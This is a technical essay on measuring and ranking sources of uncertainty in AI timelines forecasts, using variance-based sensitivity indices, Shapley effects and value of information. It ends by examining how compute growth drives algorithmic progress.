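Learning the gap instead of the growth rate also removes 47% of the variance here. The remaining spread is 0.4 years per OOM of the gap, or 1.6 years for a gap of 4 OOM and 3.2 years for a gap of 8. If the gap is above about 8.7 OOM, the forecast ends up wider than it started. More distant milestones have less certain dates. *The Shape of Things to Come*, a paper on the predictability of warming, reports that the timing of larger climate changes is also more uncertain.

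### Which news widens a forecast

The date forecast is a mixture of a narrow distribution that is probably right and a wide one that is probably wrong. News of slow growth shifts the forecast from this mixture to the wide distribution. Jonathan Rougier gives this explanation in a comment on Cook's *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026).

A more general rule uses the third moment, which is the average cubed distance from the mean. It is positive when the long tail is on the right, as it usually is for dates. Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi (2025), in *The Inherent Nonlinearity in Learning*, studied investors who receive a continuous stream of noisy signals about the value of stocks. The results hold for anyone learning about an unknown quantity from signals of this kind. If the quantity itself isn't changing, then over a short period

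change in mean = variance × precision × surprise,

change in variance = third moment × precision × surprise − a steady decline.

The surprise is how far the signal exceeds what the forecaster expected, and the steady decline is the variance that learning removes whichever direction the news points. When the forecast has a long right tail, a signal pointing to later dates pushes the variance up, and one pointing to earlier dates pushes it down. Dew-Becker and colleagues use the opposite case to explain why stock prices become more volatile when they fall. Investors who fear crashes have forecasts with a long left tail, so bad news makes them less certain.

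Most published AI timelines, including Lifland's forecast from December 2025, have a long right tail. Forecasters should therefore tend to sound more confident after evidence that shortens their timelines than after equally good evidence that lengthens them. Growing confidence during a run of fast progress is partly due to the distribution's shape, and is a poor guide to how good the evidence was.

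For a yes-or-no question, news increases the variance if it moves the probability toward 50%. Cook models an unknown success rate with a beta distribution. In that model, seeing a success always reduces the variance if the odds against it were no worse than 2 to 1, but at longer odds it may not. For example, a forecaster might think that about one in ten promising training methods works at scale, and represent the success rate with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. Seeing one method work would then raise the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.11.

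Ruling out possibilities can have the same effect. *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information* (Chen, 2011) shows that learning that a quantity lies in a narrower interval doesn't always reduce its variance. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance each to a milestone arriving in exactly 2, 3 or 4 years, and a 10% chance to 20 years. If new evidence rules out 2 and 3 years, the probability of 20 years rises to 25%, and the standard deviation rises from 5.2 to 6.9 years.

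Hannart, Ghil and colleagues call this "disconcerting learning" in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* (2013). They trace it to surprising but inconclusive evidence, and find that it arises when the forecaster's distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails. The forecaster may end up both closer to the truth and less certain. Further evidence that confirms the surprise eventually reduces the uncertainty, so they argue against judging the progress of climate science by whether its ranges are shrinking. The same caution seems right for judging progress on AI timelines.

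A forecaster can use this excuse only so often, because movement and narrowing have to match on average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this equality as the basis for statistical tests of correct updating. A forecaster whose dates move by large amounts year after year without narrowing is probably updating badly or using a wrong model.

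### Products and interactions

When independent inputs add up, their separate explained variances account for the whole variance of the forecast. When they multiply, something is left over. For two independent quantities U and V,

Var(UV) = mean(V)² × Var(U) + mean(U)² × Var(V) + Var(U) × Var(V).

Learning U alone removes the term containing mean(V)², and learning V alone removes the term containing mean(U)². The interaction term, which is the product of the two variances, disappears only when the forecaster knows both U and V.

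Dividing by the growth rate is the same as multiplying by 1/growth, which in the example has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.16. With a gap of mean 6 and variance 4, the formula gives a variance of 5.76 + 5.76 + 0.64 = 12.16. The interaction term, 0.64, is only 5% of the total because each factor's standard deviation is a third of its mean.

Interactions account for a much larger share of the variance when the inputs are uncertain by factors of several, as they are in AI forecasting. In the forecast Y = C + A + D, the inputs are the contributions of compute, algorithms and data, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and they are independent and normally distributed. Learning C removes 56% of the variance in Y. If the forecast is converted to a plain multiple, so that 3 OOMs becomes 1,000 times, learning C removes 1.4% of the variance, learning A 0.2% and learning D about 0.01%. Interactions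 make up the remaining 98%.

The forecaster knows the same things in both calculations. On the plain scale, almost all of the variance comes from a few draws in which all the inputs are favorable, and learning one input seldom shows the forecaster whether the real case is one of them. An analyst who ran a Monte Carlo simulation and recorded effective compute as a multiple could therefore wrongly conclude that no input was worth investigating. Recording the logarithm of that multiple would avoid the mistake.

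### A bottleneck

Logarithms don't help when one input limits another. Suppose progress by some date can go only as far as both compute and data allow:

progress = min(compute-supported, data-supported).

Compute supports 2 or 4 OOM of progress, data supports 3 or 6, and the four combinations are equally likely.

| | Data supports 3 OOM | Data supports 6 OOM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute supports 2 OOM | 2 | 2 |
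| Compute supports 4 OOM | 3 | 4 |

Progress has a mean of 2.75 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.83. It will be exactly 2 OOM if compute is low, and 3 or 4 OOM, with a standard deviation of 0.5, if compute is high. On average, learning whether compute is low or high removes 82% of the variance.

Learning whether data is scarce or ample removes only 9% of the forecast's variance on average. If data is scarce, progress will be 2 or 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the standard deviation falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If data is ample, progress will be 2 or 4 OOM, and the standard deviation rises to 1.0. Ample data widens the forecast because it removes the 3 OOM cap that scarce data would put on progress, so the outcome varies as much as compute does.

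Data is more uncertain than compute, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM against 1.0. If the two amounts added up, learning data would remove 69% of the variance. In the bottleneck case it removes little, because data is the limit in only one of the four combinations. If data supported 6 or 12 OOM, it would be twice as uncertain, yet learning it would remove none of the variance. An input's own spread is a poor guide to its importance when another input may be the limit. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of how much usable data AI developers have.

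The order of learning matters too. Once the forecaster knows the level of compute, data settles the forecast if compute is high and is irrelevant if compute is low. Averaged over both cases, learning data after compute removes 18% of the original variance, twice what it removes when learned first. Economists call such pieces of information complements. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, point out that valuing a piece of news in isolation leaves out how far it complements or substitutes for other news. A forecaster with money for one investigation at a time should investigate compute first, and data only if compute turns out high.

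### Long tails and "never"

Division also produces long tails from inputs that have none. The standard example comes from climate science. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, write the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as

warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f),

where f measures how strongly feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, amplify the initial warming. They illustrate it with a normal distribution for f that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. At the mean, warming is 3.4°C. One standard deviation lower it is 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher it is 5.5°C, so the same step in f adds more than twice as much warming as it takes away. As f approaches 1, warming grows without limit.

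In a timelines forecast, the growth rate has the same role as 1 − f. Suppose the gap is exactly 6 OOM and growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 OOM a year. The median time to the milestone is 6 years, but there is a 10% chance that it takes more than 30 years, a 1% chance of more than 300, and a 0.1% chance of more than 3,000. The tail shrinks so slowly that neither the mean nor the variance is finite. A Monte Carlo run would still produce a standard deviation, because any finite set of draws has one, but a longer run would usually produce a larger one.

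If the gap is also uncertain, learning the growth rate always helps the forecaster, because any rate above zero leaves a finite spread. But the remaining variance, averaged over the possible growth rates, is infinite. The total variance is infinite too, so the share that the growth rate explains is undefined.

Many forecasts also leave some probability for "never", or for a date beyond the model's last simulated year. Analysts sometimes enter a placeholder date for these cases, which makes the variance finite but arbitrary. Suppose that in the gap example there is also a 5% chance, unrelated to the gap or to growth, that the milestone never arrives, and the analyst enters this as 100 years. The standard deviation rises from 3.5 to 21 years, and the share of variance removed by learning the growth rate falls from 47% to 1.2%. A placeholder of 200 years would double that standard deviation,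 but the 10th to 90th percentile range is 3.7 to 14.5 years with either placeholder.

### Choosing a measure of spread

The choice of how to measure spread can reverse a conclusion. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, used the same model and concluded the opposite. They objected that Roe and Baker had measured the spread of f by its standard deviation but the spread of warming by the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C. That probability stays between 0.18 and 0.20 as the standard deviation of f goes from 0.10 to 0.20. But the standard deviation of warming and the range that holds the middle half of its distribution both shrink roughly in proportion to the spread of f, and faster when that spread is large.

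Hannart and colleagues are right that the probability of a fixed interval doesn't measure spread. For an interval a little above the center, the probability is near zero when the distribution is very narrow, rises as the distribution widens, levels off and then falls. By this measure, no input would ever be worth learning, because the average probability after learning an input always equals the probability before. In the gap example without "never", the chance that the milestone takes between 10 and 14 years is 9.5%. It falls to 2.3% if growth is fast and rises to 38% if growth is slow, and the weighted average of those is still 9.5%.

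Frankel and Kamenica identify the measures of uncertainty that never rise on average when we learn an input. These measures are concave, meaning that a blend of two forecasts always scores at least as high as the average of their two scores. A forecast made before learning an input is a blend of the forecasts that would follow each possible answer. Variance and standard deviation are both concave wherever variance is finite.

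Entropy is also concave, and it can handle "never". To calculate it, the forecaster divides the possible outcomes into categories, such as decades plus "never", and computes

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each category. The result is in bits. It is zero when one category is certain, and 1 bit for two equally likely categories. Like variance, entropy can still rise after a particular piece of news: a trial result that raises a training method's chance of working from 10% to 50% raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

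Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how far apart they are. In the bottleneck example, learning that data is ample lowers the entropy from 1.5 bits to 1 bit but raises the standard deviation, because two outcomes remain instead of three and they are further apart. On average, learning the data input removes a third of the entropy but only 9% of the variance. This is a weakness for AI timelines, because confusing 2030 with 2031 would count the same as confusing 2030 with "never" if each had its own category.

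An extreme tail doesn't distort percentile ranges, and they usually narrow on average, but they aren't guaranteed to. In the gap example, the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile falls from 8.4 years to an average of 6.2. But a milestone might have an 8% chance of arriving in 2 years, an 84% chance of arriving in 10 and an 8% chance of arriving in 50. The 10th and 90th percentiles are then both 10 years, so the range is zero. Suppose the forecaster then learns an input with two equally likely values. One rules out 50 years and raises the chance of 2 years to 16%, and the other rules out 2 years and raises the chance of 50 years to 16%. The range becomes 8 years in the first case and 40 in the second, so it widens whichever value the forecaster learns. Yet the average variance falls from 127 to 112, and the entropy falls in both cases.

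The jump happens because an 80% interval leaves out a tail with less than 10% probability but extends into one with slightly more. Forecasters can guard against it by giving several percentiles and stating the probability of "never" separately, which makes it easy to see when the interval changed because a tail crossed 10%.

No measure of uncertainty is best for every purpose, because how much uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Frankel and Kamenica prove that for every concave measure that is zero under certainty, there is a decision in which it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth. Variance corresponds to guessing a number and being penalized by the squared error, which reasonably describes very few decisions about AI. If a choice between two actions depends on whether a probability exceeds 50%, news is valuable only when it moves the probability across that threshold,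 so a rise from 49% to 90% matters but one from 51% to 90% does not. A government that would act only if a milestone were likely before 2030 might gain nothing from learning an input that halves the spread of dates after 2040.

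## Measures that rank inputs when they are correlated

A forecaster who can afford to investigate only one input needs a way to rank them. The usual measure is the first-order index, an input's explained variance divided by the total variance of the forecast:

first-order index of X = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y).

By the law of total variance, this index is the share of the forecast's variance that learning X removes on average, whether or not the inputs are independent. If variance is the measure of spread, the input with the highest index is the best one to learn first.

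In the example Y = C + A + D, when C and A have a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices are 0.75 for compute, 0.65 for algorithms and 0.06 for data. At a correlation of −0.5, they are 0.36 for compute, 0.09 for algorithms and 0.16 for data. Data is the least uncertain of the three inputs, but at −0.5 learning it narrows the forecast more than learning algorithms does, because a higher value for algorithms then lowers the expected value for compute, which partly offsets it in the sum.

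The ranking applies only to learning a single input. At a correlation of −0.5, compute and data have the two highest indices, but learning both removes 52% of the variance, while learning compute and algorithms removes 84%.

Specialists in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output, have disagreed about using the index this way. Da Veiga, Wahl and Gamboa (2008), in *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs*, recommend it for finding the input that would reduce the variance most, whether or not the inputs are independent. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, write that correlation prevents analysts from reading this ranking directly from the indices, because the variance no longer splits into separate shares. They are right that the shares no longer add up to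 100%, but Da Veiga and colleagues have the stronger case, because the ranking depends only on how much variance each input would remove if the forecaster learned it first.

### Sobol's decomposition and the total index

The indices are often called Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who derived them for independent inputs by splitting the forecast into pieces. One piece is the overall mean. Each input then has a piece of its own, which for C is

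f(C) = E[Y|C] − E[Y],

the amount by which learning C moves the forecaster's mean. Each pair of inputs has a piece for whatever learning both adds to the two separate movements, and so on for larger groups. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, give the conditions under which this split is unique. If the inputs are independent, and each piece averages zero over every input it depends on, there is only one way to do it. The pieces are then uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of Y.

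For a gap divided by a growth rate, in the earlier example, the gap's own piece has 47% of the variance, the growth rate's has 47%, and the piece for the pair has the remaining 5%, within rounding. The total index of an input adds up every piece in which it appears, so it is 53% for the gap and 53% for the growth rate. An equivalent definition is

total index of X = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

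This is the share of the original variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except X. Learning X last would remove that same share.

With independent inputs, the total index is never below the first-order index, and the difference between them measures interactions. For example, when the inputs are independent and growth in effective compute is expressed as a multiple instead of a number of OOMs, compute has a first-order index of 1.4% and a total index of 99.5%. If compute stayed unknown, that forecast would stay almost as wide as before, whatever else the forecaster learned.

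Correlation breaks the decomposition even for a plain sum. At a correlation of 0.5, learning that C is 1 OOM above its mean raises the mean of Y by 1.4 OOM, and the same news about A raises it by 1.625. Each figure includes what the input reveals about the other, so adding the two pieces counts that information twice. The piece for the pair has to take it out again:

f(C,A) = −0.4 × (C − mean of C) − 0.625 × (A − mean of A).

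The formula produces an interaction between C and A even though they don't interact in this forecast. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show the same thing for any weighted sum of two correlated normal inputs. The pieces are also correlated now, so their variances add up to 4.42, although the variance of Y is 2.60. Calculating the pair's share instead as the variance that C and A explain together minus what each explains alone gives −47%.

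Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, adapt the decomposition to correlated inputs. They give each piece its own variance plus its covariances with other pieces, so the shares add up to 100%. For a plain sum, each input's share is then its covariance with Y divided by the variance of Y. At a correlation of 0.5, that gives compute 54%, algorithms 40% and data 6%. But the shares can be negative, and at a correlation of −0.9 algorithms would get −22%. Owen and Prieur also point out that the method's conditions exclude correlated normal inputs, which most forecasters would use. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, later proved under much milder conditions that a decomposition exists, and that it is unique only once the analyst has chosen how to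 construct the pieces. They note that a different choice could give different pieces.

### Why the total index can be the smaller one

At a correlation of 0.5, compute (C) has a total index of 0.29, far below its first-order index of 0.75. Learning A lowers the variance of C from 1.00 to 0.75, so learning C last removes only 0.75 from the forecast's variance, which is 29% of the original 2.60. Learning C first removes 1.96, or 75%, because it also narrows A.

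An earlier paper by Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrates this with overlapping circles. In the example, the forecaster can remove 0.75 units of variance only by learning C, 0.48 only by learning A, and 1.21 by learning either. The first-order indices count the 1.21 twice, once for each input, and the total indices leave it out. The circles cannot represent a correlation of −0.5, where learning C last removes 0.75 and learning A last removes 0.48, but learning both removes only 0.84. The overlap would need an area of −0.39, because each input removes more variance once the forecaster knows the other.

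| | First-order | Total | Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correlation 0.5** | | | |
| C, compute | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| A, algorithms | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| D, data | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sum before rounding | 1.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| **Correlation −0.5** | | | |
| C, compute | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| A, algorithms | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| D, data | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sum before rounding | 0.61 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

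A quantity can have a total index of zero and still be well worth learning. In the earlier case, investment in AI accounts for half the variance of C and half the variance of A. Investment doesn't appear in the formula for Y, so a forecaster who already knows C, A and D gains nothing from learning it. Yet its first-order index is 0.62, ten times that of data. A forecaster who ranks only the quantities in the model would leave it out.

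### Shapley effects

The Shapley effects in the table divide the variance into shares that are never negative and add up to 100%. They come from a method the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst considers every order in which the members could join, records how much each one adds on joining, and averages over the orders. Here the members are inputs, and an input's contribution is how much the variance falls when the forecaster learns it.

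Three inputs can be learned in six orders. When A and C have a correlation of 0.5, C removes 1.96 in the three orders where it comes before A and 0.75 in the three where it comes after. That averages to 1.355, or 52% of the total variance of 2.60. A removes 1.69 when it comes before C and 0.48 when it comes after, which averages to 1.085, or 42%. D always removes 0.16, or 6%.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Owen and Prieur call "very compelling". The conditions are that the shares add up to the whole, members who always contribute equally get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and each member's shares from two separate games add up to its share from the combined game.

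Shapley effects suit a report that has to divide the uncertainty among all the inputs without double counting. They also help simplify a model, because, as Iooss and Prieur note, an input with a Shapley effect near zero matters neither through interactions nor through correlation, so an analyst can safely hold it constant. But a Shapley effect averages over all the orders in which the inputs could be learned, so it doesn't tell a forecaster which to learn first. At a correlation of −0.5, algorithms have a Shapley effect of 29% and data 16%, but learning the data input first would remove 16% of the variance, compared with 9% for the algorithms input.

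These shares also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst adds a second measure of compute that is perfectly correlated with C, such as the electricity used for training if efficiency were known exactly. At a correlation of 0.5 between C and A, the two measures of compute would get 30% each and algorithms 34%. Algorithms would then rank first, even though learning compute would still remove 75% of the variance and learning algorithms 65%.

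### Estimating the first-order index from a Monte Carlo run

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) lists Sobol' indices among the methods that require independent inputs. That is true of the decomposition and of the standard algorithms, but a forecaster can estimate first-order indices for correlated inputs from one ordinary Monte Carlo run. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke (2013), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, describe a method that sorts the draws into bins:

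1. Draw many sets of inputs, say 10,000, from their joint distribution. For a correlation of 0.5 between C and A, draw two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. Then set C to its mean plus z₁, and A to its mean plus 0.8 × (0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂). Draw D separately.
2. Compute Y for each set, and the variance of Y over all the sets.
3. Sort the sets by C and cut them into 50 bins of 200, so that C is nearly constant within each bin.
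4. Compute the variance of Y within each bin, and average these variances. This estimates the remaining variance after learning C.
5. Divide the average by the total variance and subtract the result from 1.

In the example, the average variance within bins should be close to 0.64 and the total variance close to 2.60, which gives an index of about 0.75. The forecaster can get the indices of A and D by sorting the same draws by each input in turn, without running the model again.

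The bins shouldn't be too wide or hold too few draws. With only five bins, C still varies a good deal within each one, and the estimated index would be near 0.68 even with unlimited draws. With only five draws per bin, an input unrelated to the forecast would appear to explain about 20% of the variance, because each bin's mean fits its few draws too closely. Dividing by four instead of five when computing each bin's variance corrects this on average. Shuffling the values of C among the draws is an easy check, since any sizable index that remains must be noise. Da Veiga and colleagues avoid bins by fitting smooth curves to the mean and variance of Y as C changes.

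Borgonovo and colleagues tested their method on a sum of 21 normal inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Seven inputs had a weight of −4, seven a weight of 2 and seven a weight of 1. The estimates approached the exact values as the sample grew from 4,000 to 64,000 draws. Ranking the inputs by their weights would be wrong, because each input with a weight of 2 explains 6% of the variance, while each with a weight of 1 explains 9%. A high value of any input suggests that the seven with a weight of −4 are also high, which lowers the sum, and a weight of 2 offsets more of that effect than a weight of 1.

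Software written for independent inputs can give wrong results without warning when the inputs are correlated. A common algorithm draws two samples and swaps one input's values between them, which breaks that input's correlation with the others. Given correlated draws from the example, it would return an index of 0.54 for compute instead of 0.75.

Total indices and Shapley effects are harder to estimate. For a total index, the forecaster has to hold all the other inputs nearly constant at once. With ten inputs and ten bins for each of the other nine, that would take a billion bins. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so analysts usually estimate Shapley effects from a random sample of orders.

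### One-at-a-time charts

Many published models come with a simpler chart, called a tornado chart. To make one, the analyst moves one input from its 10th to its 90th percentile while holding the others at their medians, and draws a bar for the change in the forecast. The analyst repeats this for each input and sorts the bars by length. In the example, the bars are 2.56 OOM long for compute, 2.05 for algorithms and 1.03 for data.

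Each bar shows the effect of setting an input, so its length is the same at any correlation. The bar for algorithms is twice as long as the bar for data even at a correlation of −0.5, where learning data would narrow the forecast more than learning algorithms would. When the inputs are independent and add up, the bars rank them correctly, but a reader can still misjudge the differences because explained variance is proportional to the square of a bar's length. The bar for compute is 2.5 times as long as the bar for data, but learning compute removes about six times as much variance.

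The chart also depends on where the analyst holds the other inputs. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) distinguishes global methods, which cover the full distribution of the inputs, from local methods, which make small changes around one setting. A tornado chart moves each input a long way, but all its bars start from the same setting. In the bottleneck example, moving data from 3 to 6 OOM changes nothing if the analyst holds compute at 2 OOM, so data gets no bar. If the analyst holds compute at 4 OOM, the bar for data is 1 OOM long.

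These charts are quick to make and good for catching mistakes, such as an input that pushes the forecast in the wrong direction. But when inputs are correlated or limit one another, the charts are a poor basis for deciding what to investigate.

### Which input would change a decision

A narrower forecast may not change what anyone does. The value of information measures how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker could learn an input beforehand:

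value of learning X = E[best expected payoff given X] − best expected payoff without X.

It is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore the news.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The more expensive systems are stronger. With expected damage added, the totals are €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the middle system is the best choice. Learning the exact strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, more than learning any other input, because that system might turn out to be strong enough. But its strength has no effect on the damage expected under the middle system, so a forecaster trying to narrow the damage forecast for that system would give this input a first-order index of zero.

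Learning the largest load the system will face would be worth €1.88 million, more than learning all the other inputs together. Straub and colleagues leave this load out of their ranking because it is a random event that no study could reveal in advance. Some inputs to an AI timelines forecast, such as the date of an unexpected invention, may also be impossible to learn in advance.

The two ways of ranking inputs agree when the decision is to choose a number and the penalty is the squared error. Straub and colleagues show that, in this case, the value of learning X divided by the value of learning everything equals the first-order index.

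The ranking can reverse for other decisions. Suppose a government can afford to monitor large data centers or track research on algorithms, but not both. It prefers to monitor data centers if compute will contribute more OOMs than algorithms, and to track research if algorithms will contribute more. It currently expects compute to contribute 0.5 OOM more, so it plans to monitor data centers. Investment affects C and A as before, and chip supply, which is independent of investment, accounts for the other half of the variance of C.

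Learning the level of investment would remove 62% of the variance of total growth, Y, and learning chip supply would remove 19%. But high investment raises C and A by nearly the same amount, so learning its level would change the government's choice in only about 0.02% of cases, compared with 24% for chip supply. If the government could pay for only one study before choosing, it should study chip supply.

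## How closely compute, algorithms and data move together

In the three-input example, learning the compute input cuts the forecast's spread by 50% if the correlation between compute and algorithms is 0.5, and by 20% if it is −0.5. Nobody can calculate this correlation from repeated observations, because it describes how the two inputs vary across possible futures, and there is only one past. Researchers have to infer it from how developers come up with better algorithms. The most explicit theory is in the 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues on time horizons and compute slowdowns.

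### How experiments turn compute into algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. They use a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the algorithmic multiplier itself, not its contribution in OOMs, and E is the compute developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up with more experiments. The positive exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

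Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A = k × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where k is a constant. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

rate of change of log g_A = λ × g_E − β × g_A,

where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute. In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

Suppose λ/β is 1 and experiment compute grows in step with training compute. If both grow by 0.6 OOM a year, algorithms also add 0.6, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year. If compute growth halves to 0.3, algorithmic growth eventually halves too, and the total falls to 0.6. A forecaster who treated compute and algorithms as independent would leave algorithmic growth at 0.6 and expect a total of 0.9.

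That forecaster would be right on the first day of the slowdown, because algorithms respond with a lag. Once g_A is close to its new steady value, the remaining gap halves every

ln 2 / (λ × g_E)

years, with g_E measured in natural logarithms. If λ is 1, this half-life is six months when compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, and a year when it grows by 0.3. Whitfill and colleagues also put the half-life at a matter of months, and slightly longer in a slowdown. In the example, effective compute would grow at 0.9 OOM a year just after the slowdown, 0.70 a year later and 0.64 after two years. Ignoring the link therefore does little harm in a forecast for the next few months and a lot in a forecast for the next five years. The equation also leaves out the time developers need to train and release a model.

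The correlation between compute and algorithms is below 1 because nobody knows λ/β exactly and because other factors, such as luck and talent, must also affect algorithms. Without those two sources of uncertainty, learning the path of compute would also reveal the path of algorithms.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep improving at its past rate. An AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed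 more because a larger share of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows.

The delays depend heavily on how capability responds to compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less than the one before, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

To check this response, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost linearly with compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave 2.8 times the time horizon.

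Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, and it concerns only how capability responds to compute. The correlation depends on algorithms responding to experiment compute, which they assume but don't test. OpenAI's history could hardly have tested this assumption, because compute and the time horizon both grew at nearly constant rates until 2025, so we can't tell from it what would happen if compute growth changed.

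### Researchers as a substitute for compute

People produce algorithms too, so a compute slowdown might matter less if companies kept hiring. Whitfill and colleagues allow for this in an appendix by replacing E with a combination of compute and staff, E^(1−α) × L^α. Rough estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff matter considerably in this version, but compute has been growing so much faster that it still accounts for most of the progress.

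The same estimates give a rough value for the correlation. If staff numbers don't respond to compute, each extra OOM of compute brings (1 − 0.67) × 0.95 = 0.31 OOM of algorithmic gains. In the three-input example, where compute has a standard deviation of 1.0 and algorithms 0.8, that implies a correlation of 0.31 / 0.8 = 0.39. Learning C would then cut the spread of the forecast by 46%, compared with 33% if the inputs were independent.

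If staff numbers rise and fall with compute because the same investors pay for both, each OOM of compute brings 0.95 OOM of algorithmic gains. Uncertainty about compute would then by itself give algorithms a standard deviation of 0.95, more than the 0.8 in the example. A forecaster who learns that compute growth has slowed therefore needs to know why, because a chip shortage that doesn't affect hiring calls for a smaller revision to the algorithms forecast than a collapse in investment does.

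The theory assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, and progress speeds up without more compute. If one is possible, algorithms could improve rapidly while compute grows slowly, which would weaken the correlation and give the distribution for algorithms a long upper tail. Some correlation would remain, because AI researchers and their experiments both need chips. Epoch AI finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would hold back this feedback loop, but calls the evidence shaky.

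METR has looked for signs of this in Anthropic's models. It estimated that their progress on an index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still running in late 2026. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused that. Progress at Anthropic didn't speed up until late 2025, so each company may have had the same one-time gain at a different date. If so, the 1.9-fold speed-up is weak evidence about whether AI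 labor can replace compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

More compute can also make algorithms more valuable without any new research, because some algorithms improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but warned that their extrapolation ignored this dependence on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later examined where that gain came from.

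Its experiments removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlapped.

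The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the estimated total reduction, a factor of 3,360, when measured on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same progress might have reduced compute by a factor of only 20. Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from using a couple of inventions at ever larger scale.

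In the two points Epoch AI quotes from the LSTM comparison, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each extra OOM of compute added about 0.42 OOM to the advantage. That would be a strong link between compute and algorithms, but a forecaster can't simply assume it will continue, because it describes an advantage over a design that nobody uses for leading models anymore.

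*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates the problem using mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. As developers train them with more compute, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. For a forecast that starts today, it makes sense to use today's best algorithm as the reference. Extra compute then moves a developer along that algorithm's known curve and counts entirely toward C. Scale dependence then makes A depend on C only through future innovations.

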